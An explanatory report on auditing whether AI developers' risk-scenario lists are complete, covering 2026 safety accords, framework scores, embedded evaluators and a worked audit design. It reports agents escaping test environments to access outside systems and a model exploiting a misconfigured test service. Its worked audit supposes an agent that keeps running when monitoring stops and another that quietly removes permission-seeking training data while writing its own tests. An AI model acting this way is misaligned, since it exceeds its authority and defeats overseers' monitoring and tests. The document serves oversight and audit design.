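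The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

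Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" (reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). An auditor of the town's flood defences with the same instructions would test the river gauge and the drain pumps. If they worked, she could sign her report without asking about groundwater. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to set standards. They could use those meetings to ask auditors to check the list of risks as well.

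| Source of the duty | What the developer does | What an assessor learns about the list |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, compulsory risks | Includes four named risks | It covers a reference set of four |
| EU Code, scenarios | Writes an "appropriate" number | Little, without a stated standard |
| California's SB 53 | Publishes a framework and follows it | Whether the developer kept its own promises |
| White House accord | Has an outsider check its controls | Whether controls for the listed risks work |

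### Choosing categories and leaving others out

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the fullest evaluation of the frameworks so far, found that nine of 12 developers monitor two to four categories of risk. The usual categories are cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Google DeepMind is the only developer to cover all four categories suggested in the evaluation. OpenAI divides the risk from autonomous models into subcategories such as self-replication and undermining safeguards.

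OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk. The risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not possible with existing technology), and either instantaneous or irremediable. Neither company explains which criterion each excluded risk fails.

Some of these criteria are poor filters for a search and make more sense for choosing which risks to test for. Requiring a risk to be measurable excludes those that nobody yet knows how to measure, which probably include the newest. The "net new" criterion works like the novelty rule in the conservation scans, and could exclude a familiar danger that AI makes much more common. A developer could keep a long list of every risk it has considered and a short list of those it tests for, with a reason for leaving each of the others off the short list.

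Cohere, a Canadian developer, leaves out radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because, it argues, studies of how likely these abilities are to arise and cause harm are immature and often lack a clear theory of how the harm would happen. Since Cohere states its reason, an auditor can examine and dispute it. But weak evidence about a danger doesn't show that the danger is small. The analysts at Yucca Mountain couldn't leave out a volcanic eruption just because eruptions are hard to predict.

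### Scores for the search

Stelling and her colleagues, most of them at the safety organisation SaferAI, scored each of the 12 frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. For identifying risks, the median was 16% and the highest score was OpenAI's 32%.

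These criteria bear most directly on what a list omits:

| What the framework should do | Scores |
|---|---|
| Cover the known categories of risk | Highest: OpenAI 63%, Google DeepMind 43% |
| Justify the categories it leaves out | Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 above 10% |
| Commit to searching for unknown risks | Nine developers at 0%, the other three at no more than 10% |
| Model how each risk could cause harm | Meta 41%, xAI 31%, the rest 4–29% |
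| Look for new kinds of risk after release | Meta and Cohere 50%, most others 10% or less |

A score of 10% means that a framework barely covers the point. For example, NVIDIA wrote that it may test for "emerging risks". The standard behind the near-zero scores is possible to meet, because an early version of OpenAI's framework included a "dedicated workstream" for finding new categories and described its list as "almost certainly not exhaustive".

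As written, Meta's process for identifying new risks after release is among the best. It includes workshops and periodic exercises, and Meta says it may add "entirely new risk domains". However, Stelling and colleagues point out that Meta adds a risk only when a model could carry out the whole threat scenario. Meta would not add a new kind of attack if a model could do only nine of its ten steps, even if a person could do the tenth.

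The evaluation covers only what developers have promised in their frameworks. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but earned no credit for it because a past experiment isn't a commitment. A developer may therefore search harder than its score suggests, or less hard than it promised. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third overall. (Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score.)

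Even a score of 100% would show only that the developer had promised a search, because the criteria cover whether a process exists and not how many scenarios it finds or misses.

The scores for Anthropic apply to version 2.2 of its framework, from May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) now provides for risk reports and sets rules for external reviewers, including how they are chosen and what access they get. These reviewers would be well placed to ask what the reports leave out.

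The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a more recent rating from a different organisation, grades nine companies on risk assessment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C+, and four companies failed. The grades cover much more than the search for unknown risks, so they can't show whether the near-zero scores have improved. In December 2025, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that more companies were evaluating their models, but the range of risks was still narrow and external reviews were "far from independent".

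### The open problems of 2026

Two papers from 2026 try to explain why the lists are so thin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts the difficulties into three kinds: unsettled science, AI practices that conflict with established risk management, and measures that everyone agrees on but developers haven't implemented. This distinction helps auditors, who can reasonably insist on a remedy only for the third kind.

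They report that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. They give no figure for "most", but the claim fits the scores above. Misuse is hard to anticipate partly because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. A developer that lists misuses of a chatbot will miss some that become possible once a customer gives the same model access to a bank account.

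*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They worried that any practical model covers only a few of the possible scenarios and so may systematically understate the total risk. The paper therefore suggests treating many current estimates as lower bounds. Such estimates would be useful for comparing precautions but much less so for showing that a system is safe, which requires an upper bound.

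Leaving out scenarios lowers an estimate, as Kaplan and Garrick's curve showed, but doesn't make it a lower bound. Suppose analysts list ten kinds of cyberattack and predict $50 million of damage a year. If they were too pessimistic, the real figure for those ten might be $20 million. Even if unlisted attacks add another $20 million, the total of $40 million is still below the estimate. Analysts can treat an estimate as a lower bound only if they have also avoided overestimating the damage from the scenarios they listed.

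An incomplete set of scenarios can also skew comparisons between precautions. A precaution that blocks only listed attacks will look better than it should next to one that also stops unlisted attacks, because the comparison counts only the listed ones.

According to the paper, nobody has objective criteria for a "sufficient" set of scenarios. Cybersecurity comes closest, because analysts have a shared catalogue of attackers' techniques called MITRE ATT&CK, but coverage is partial even there. No equivalent exists for CBRN weapons, manipulation or loss of control, so an auditor in those fields has no obvious reference set to check scenarios against.

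Researchers therefore have to choose a sample of scenarios. In one method the paper reviews, analysts sort possible attacks by attacker, target and means, then pick representative ones to model in detail. Six options for each would give 216 combinations, so a study of ten would include less than 5% of them. Those ten might still be representative, but the analysts would need to explain why.

The two papers and the SaferAI evaluation support one another, but they are not independent, because Henry Papadatos of SaferAI is an author of all three. Ziosi was a vice-chair of one of the groups that wrote the European code.

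### Agreement among published lists

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from published frameworks and classifications into one database. Its first edition, in 2024, sorted 777 risks from 43 documents into 23 subdomains, such as privacy, fraud and dangerous capabilities. The average document mentioned about eight of the 23 subdomains, and the most comprehensive mentioned 16.

These percentages are useful for spotting gaps in a particular document. Some gaps are reasonable, since a paper on chatbots has no reason to discuss weapons. Even a document with a high percentage may be incomplete, because the MIT researchers built the 23 subdomains from already published risks. They later added a subdomain for risks from AI systems interacting with one another, so a document that mentioned 16 of the original 23 but not the new one fell from 70% to 67%.

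It is tempting to take some comfort from risks that appear in document after document. If 30 lists all include cyberattacks and few include anything unusual, perhaps little is missing. But people who write these lists read one another's work, so the lists aren't independent searches. Suppose there are 40 risks in total and the first author lists ten of them. A second author reads that list, copies eight risks from it and adds two of her own. The capture-recapture formula then puts the total at

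10 × 10 / 8 = 12.5

Together, the two lists contain 12 different risks, which is 30% of the total, but they appear to be 96% complete. Each further author who copies in the same way will make the agreement look stronger.

The developers' frameworks have this problem as well. Most came after Anthropic's and resemble it. Regulators drew on the frameworks when they wrote their rules, and developers now write frameworks to satisfy those rules. When a framework matches the four compulsory risks in the European code, the match is partly a result of this borrowing, as it is between national and international lists for nuclear waste. The agreement is good evidence that people take these four risks seriously, but it doesn't show how many others they have missed.

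### Testing the lists against the incidents of 2026

Developers can check their scenarios against real incidents, which are not drawn from any framework. In 2026, several developers disclosed that AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, had got out of their test environments during evaluations. Infosecurity Magazine reports four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from a test and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models had reached beyond their test environments.

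An auditor should decide how closely an entry must match this danger before checking whether the developers had listed it, because the answer depends on that rule. Here, only frameworks published before 2026 count. A framework matches by category if the incidents fit under one of its headings. It matches by pathway only if it describes a developer testing an agent, the agent getting out of the test environment, and the agent entering an outside organisation's system.

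This level of detail is fair because each step calls for a different precaution. Requiring the framework to name the outside organisation would be too strict, since no list could pass.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) gives the dates of five frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues describe their contents:

| Developer | Date of framework | Category that fits the incidents |
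|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Cyberattacks, autonomous models |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Loss of control |
| Meta | July 2025 | Cyberattacks |
| xAI | August 2025 | Cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Cyberattacks, loss of control |

All five match by category, but none of the risks that Stelling and colleagues describe matches by pathway. In a Meta scenario close to the third step, AI breaks into a well-protected company network without human help, but the attack serves a goal such as demanding a ransom. OpenAI's subcategory for undermining safeguards is close to the second step. Neither the scenario nor the subcategory starts with the developer's own test.

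A scenario's starting point determines which precautions would help. A developer worried about criminals using its model to hack might test the model's hacking skills and then restrict who can use it. Restricting customers does not stop an agent from escaping during the test, and running more tests creates more chances to escape. The escape, which was not on the list of scenarios, began with a test meant as a precaution against one that was. Slovic and colleagues' checklist includes this kind of side effect, with levees as the example.

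Analysts could have imagined this pathway. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that a model taking a hacking test had found a misconfigured service on the computer running the test and used it to get the answer. The model didn't reach an outside organisation, but it used a gap in the test environment in a way its testers hadn't planned. The European Code also applies to a model's whole life, including development, and the European Commission notes that the Code's lists of risk factors include autonomy and the use of models as agents. An analyst who combined "development" with "autonomous agent" could have arrived at something like these incidents, so missing them looks more like the omissions Garrick complained about than a failure of imagination.

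Developers could reply that their frameworks are about catastrophes and that incidents like these fall far short of one, which is a reasonable defence of a list that is meant to be short. But the same three steps could end in the network of a hospital or a power company, so the incidents are at least precursors, like the stuck valves. A list of catastrophes should include scenarios in which the steps end that way.

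The test uses a single kind of incident, selected because it happened, so it doesn't show what share of all pathways the frameworks cover. It is also biased against the developers, because a pathway that they listed and blocked would never have produced an incident. To estimate coverage, someone would have to collect every serious AI incident and near miss of the year, including attempts that safeguards stopped, and ask people who hadn't read the frameworks to describe each pathway before anyone checked whether the frameworks included it.

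An auditor who checks the incidents of 2026 against developers' frameworks will need the old versions of those frameworks. The White House accord already asks companies to ensure that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and developers will probably add something similar to their own lists. If the auditor uses frameworks from 2027, she is likely to find all the incidents covered, including any that the earlier versions missed.

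## Which methods could audit AI scenario coverage

A check against past incidents can reveal only pathways that have already caused trouble. To find the others, an auditor needs people to search for them, and she needs a way to tell a good search from a poor one. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, point out that no test can show a hazard list to be complete, whereas one real hazard missing from it shows that it is incomplete. An audit is therefore an attempt to prove the list inadequate, and a pass is worth something only if the attempt was serious. A credible method should meet five tests:

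1. People who didn't write the list do the searching.
2. The auditor decides beforehand what result would mean that the list is inadequate, and the method can produce that result.
3. Somebody has measured how many omissions the method finds.
4. The method can reach scenarios that don't fit the authors' decomposition.
5. Another team can repeat the audit when the system changes, and compare the results.

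The simplest audit is to have an experienced outsider read the list. But Rae and colleagues report only limited evidence that expert review catches the flaws in a risk assessment. The outsider also starts from the categories already in the list, as the mechanics did with the incomplete fault tree.

This table applies the tests to six other methods, as people usually practise them:

| Method | Independent of the authors | Can return a failing result | Measured | Reaches outside the decomposition | Repeatable |
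|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured hazard identification | Partly: outsiders can lead it but need the designers | Partly: a skipped prompt fails, a badly answered one may not | Yes: finds about half, in chemical plants | Partly: only if the auditor changes the method | Yes: same prompts, new drawing |
| Morphological analysis | Partly: a second group can check exclusions, but the authors chose the parameters | Yes: pair coverage can fall below a set minimum | No: studies counted combinations, not omissions found | No: a missing parameter stays missing | Yes: analysts can reuse the grid |
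| Pre-mortem | No: the plan's own team takes part | No: people always supply reasons | No: studies measured confidence and counted reasons | Yes: nobody hands out categories | Partly: results depend on who attends |
| Horizon scanning | Yes: organisers consult many outsiders | No: it always yields a list | Partly: reviewers counted hits but not misses | Yes: contributors come from many fields | Yes: the conservation scan runs every year |
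| Red team playing an opponent | Partly: the client sets the scope | Yes: one unlisted route proves an omission | No: the evidence is mostly examples | Partly: it finds attacks but few accidents | Partly: results depend on the testers' skill |
| Parallel analysis with seeded omissions | Yes: the teams haven't seen the list | Yes: the auditor sets limits beforehand | Partly: seeds measure the search for known scenarios | Yes: if the teams divide the system differently | Partly: each round needs new seeds and people |

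Some of these entries are debatable. Structured hazard identification gets a "yes" for measurement despite its mediocre score, because an auditor who knows that a method misses half the hazards can allow for that. But the score may not carry over to AI. Ziosi and colleagues observe that general-purpose models can strain methods developed for bounded, predictable systems, so a sceptic could fairly change the entry to "partly".

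In parallel analysis, the seeds measure how well a team searches the actual system under audit, an advantage the table understates. The method still gets only "partly" because a team may find most of the seeds but few of the real omissions.

An auditor could use a pre-mortem or a horizon scan to fail a scenario list by setting a pass mark and comparing the results with the list, but that amounts to a parallel analysis with a less thorough second team.

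For a list of cyberattacks, a red team probably rates a "yes" for reaching outside the decomposition, since attackers use whatever works. But loss of control also includes accidents without an attacker, such as an agent that misreads an instruction and deletes a hospital's records. A red team looking for ways to break in is unlikely to think of such accidents.

### Ranking the methods

The five tests aren't equally important, so counting the entries isn't a good way to rank the methods. Parallel analysis with seeded omissions ranks first, followed by structured hazard identification and then red teams. Morphological analysis ranks below these because it can't reveal a missing parameter. Pre-mortems and horizon scans rank last because they can't return a failing result, which means they may improve a list but can't audit it. This ranking is a judgement, based mostly on evidence from chemical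 plants, military equipment and wildlife conservation.

There is a good case for starting with structured hazard identification. In the experience of Rae and colleagues, risk assessments often omit whole categories, such as software, human error or maintenance. They also cite a study by Carter and Smith, who compared the hazard analyses of several construction projects with a large database of foreseeable hazards and found significant gaps. AI developers score near zero for seeking unknown risks. If their lists are as thin as those scores suggest, they probably have similar gaps. A few engineers asking who or what controls an agent at each stage of development might find a dozen of these gaps in a week. Two outside teams would cost far more and find many of the same ones.

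This argument is convincing for a first audit. A developer that has never worked through its own system methodically should do that before paying for anything else. The argument is weaker once the developer has done so and claims its list is good enough, because people who repeat the same prompts will tend to miss the same scenarios. Rae and colleagues suggest that commissioning several assessments from practitioners with different backgrounds might be a cost-effective way to learn about a system's safety, even if the assessments disagree.

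### A worked audit

Suppose a developer has an AI agent that writes and runs code inside the company. The developer has listed 40 loss-of-control scenarios in which the agent exceeds its authority and causes serious harm. The developer wants to release the agent to customers and let it edit the training data for the next model.

The auditor first sets the scope. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems that arose much earlier in development. Its example is the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The auditor therefore covers the agent from its first training run to its use by customers. She leaves out misuse by criminals because the developer has a separate list for it.

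She then writes the matching rule. Every scenario must state where it starts, which safeguard fails and who suffers the harm. Two scenarios match if they start in the same place and the same safeguard fails. Two people will do the matching separately, without knowing who wrote which scenario.

She also decides that the list fails if the teams find even one new scenario that would change a safeguard or the release decision. If they find no such scenario and fewer than 70% of the seeds, she will treat the result as inconclusive.

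Neither team will see the list, so in a sense all 40 scenarios are seeds. But the teams will know many of them from other companies' published frameworks, and finding those proves little. The auditor therefore scores the teams on 12 that have never been public, mostly ones the developer added late or after an internal incident, and removes every trace of them from the briefing documents. A real developer may have plenty of such incidents. California has sued OpenAI, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. (An incident stops being useful as a seed once people can read about it.)

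Each team has four people and three weeks. Both receive the same facts about the agent's tools, permissions and monitoring, and can interview engineers. Team A is mostly safety engineers, who apply STPA to the people and software that control the agent. Team B, which includes a hospital network manager and an accident investigator, starts from harms, such as damage to another company's systems or a corrupted successor model, and works backwards.

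| | Withheld scenarios (12) | Rest of the developer's list (28) | New scenarios | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 7 | 16 | 7 | 30 |
| Team B | 6 | 14 | 8 | 28 |
| At least one team | 9 | 24 | 13 | 46 |

Together the teams found nine of the 12 seeds, or 75%, so the search was good enough for its result to count. The developer's list contains 33 of the 46 scenarios they found, a coverage of 72%. The two people matching the scenarios disagreed about three entries, and counting those as matches would raise coverage to 78%, so the auditor reports the range. Of the 13 scenarios missing from the list, the teams had only two in common, which suggests that others remain unfound.

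For each new scenario, the auditor asks which planned safeguard would stop it, and how bad the result would be if none did. Eleven of the 13 new scenarios change nothing. In one of those eleven, the agent deletes a shared test database, which the engineers can restore from a backup within an hour.

Team A noticed that agents already running keep going when an engineer switches off the monitoring software to repair it. One of them could publish faulty code that customers install, so the developer has to make the agents stop whenever monitoring stops.

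Team B's scenario begins with the agent tidying the next model's training data. It removes examples that seem to slow the work down, many of which teach a model to ask for permission. The next model asks for permission less often, but nobody notices because the agent also writes the tests. None of the planned safeguards would catch this, so the developer shouldn't let the agent edit training data yet.

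Either scenario is enough to fail the list. The developer adds all 13 scenarios, changes the monitoring and postpones the new permission. A third team of four then searches the revised system for two weeks. The auditor uses ten of the 11 new scenarios that changed no decisions as seeds. These are better substitutes for real omissions than the first 12 seeds, because the developer's own analysts had missed them. The third team finds eight of the ten seeds. It also finds four new scenarios, none of which would change a decision.

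The developer publishes the audit's exclusions with its result. The exclusions include misuse by criminals, theft of the model, accidents involving several companies' agents, and every scenario the developer dropped as too unlikely, with the reason for dropping it. A reader may well object that accidents involving several companies' agents are the most dangerous kind, and the developer would then have to defend leaving them out.

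Finally, the auditor writes down what would make the result out of date. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that an audit's findings lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. For this developer, the triggers are a much more capable model, a new tool or permission, a change to the monitoring, and an incident, at any company, that matches nothing on the list. Re-auditing after a new tool might take one team a week, whereas a new model would require repeating the whole procedure.

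### What the auditor may sign

After the third search, the auditor may sign a statement like this: "Within the published scope, a team that found eight of ten withheld scenarios found no new scenario that would change a safeguard or the release decision." She should add the date, anything she asked to see but couldn't, and a note that ten scenarios are a small sample, so the team's true success rate could be below half.

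She is not allowed to sign a statement that the list is complete, that it covers 72% or any other share of the risk, or that the agent is safe. She is also not allowed to say that no unlisted scenario could change the decision.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims. A search for missing scenarios can falsify the claim that a scenario list is complete enough but can't verify it, so the developer should make a narrower claim about how well a particular search went.

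Readers may still take a narrow statement for a broad one, which has long been a problem in financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" between the public, who believe an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, and auditors, who promise less. A scenario auditor should therefore state, on the same page as the verdict, what she hasn't certified.

### What auditors get to see

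The worked audit assumes that outsiders can examine the company from the inside, which until recently they seldom could. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators could only send questions to a model and read its answers. Companies frequently updated their systems without giving evaluators access to reassess them. Neither companies nor evaluators usually published detailed accounts of the threats they considered, so an outsider often had no list to audit.

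Access improved in autumn 2026, when developers began hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the six evaluators have desks, company equipment and internal tools. They can't see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or the design of the models. These limits would hardly hinder a coverage audit, which depends more on knowing who can switch off the monitoring than on knowing how the model works.

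OpenAI's pilot is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the arrangement as much more restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Evaluators from Apollo Research have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for such evaluations exist yet. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

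For a coverage audit, the limit on conversations is the most serious of these restrictions. As Von Arx said of employees, "They tell you what you're missing." In the worked audit, an engineer who repairs the monitoring software could have mentioned in five minutes that the agents keep running. Employees also have to feel safe talking. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such fear would make omissions harder to find, even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals.

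Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot that includes a six-week review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal tests. Transluce, a research organisation, will assess how well the tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). This review comes close to a coverage audit, but a coverage audit would also look for kinds of behaviour that nobody has named.

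A developer can mislead even an auditor who has generous access. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and judge the top two not yet feasible. An auditor can rule out significant deception only at the highest level. If the developer's diagram leaves out a network connection, both teams will probably miss every scenario that uses it. The teams should therefore check the diagram against activity records and interview people they choose themselves.

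### Who does the searching and who pays

Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* noted that few experts understand both a field such as cybersecurity and how AI is developing. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Using the same organisation at both companies is efficient, but two search teams from the same few organisations would not be very independent. A team could instead combine one AI specialist with people who know hospitals, power networks or accident investigation.

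A language model could serve as a cheap extra team. The workshop's participants saw some promise in using models as simulated experts, but the paper warns that a model's estimates reflect its training data. That data probably includes the published frameworks, so the auditor should score the model only on unpublished seeds.

Conflicts of interest are harder to fix. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's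 fees, but it still has an interest in keeping the partnership.

Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication. Letting the developer set the scope is especially damaging to an audit of scenario coverage, because the developer can exclude the scenarios its list lacks. Proposed remedies include a shared fund to pay for audits, auditors who rotate from a regulator's list, and a legal right to publish critical findings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest, observing cooling-off periods and settling disputes, but the company still chose its own assessors.

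Seeds help a little, since a team that avoids looking hard will find few of them. But the developer knows its own list and could drop hints, so the auditor shouldn't tell anyone at the company which scenarios she is scoring.

### Dangerous details and cost

A list of ways to lose control of an agent, or to use one to attack a power company, could help someone do either. The workshop's participants favoured giving different readers different amounts of detail. In the worked audit, the board and a regulator could get every scenario, and trusted technical bodies could get the categories and the failed safeguards. The public would get the verdict, the exclusions and the counts.

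A developer could misuse this arrangement to hide embarrassing findings. Clubic reports that under Anthropic's agreement with METR, the company can't veto publication and can remove only passages in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks the cuts are excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what they contained. A coverage audit should adopt the same rule and also forbid the developer from removing the number of new scenarios or the number that changed a decision.

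A written list of newly discovered dangers also puts the developer at legal risk until it has fixed them, which gives it a reason not to look for them. Some of the workshop's participants suggested legal protection for companies that disclose a risk in good faith. That protection should end if the company then does nothing about the risk.

The three teams in the worked audit need 32 person-weeks, and the auditor and the two people doing the matching might need another eight. At an assumed $10,000 per person-week, the audit would cost $400,000. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide, so the audit would cost 0.2% of one company's average yearly investment.

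Delay could cost a large developer more than the fees. The searches and the matching take about six weeks, so the developer should start while the model is still in training and leave only the last search until just before release. A small company probably couldn't afford an audit like this for every model. It could audit only the agent permission whose misuse would do the most harm, and list the others among the published exclusions.
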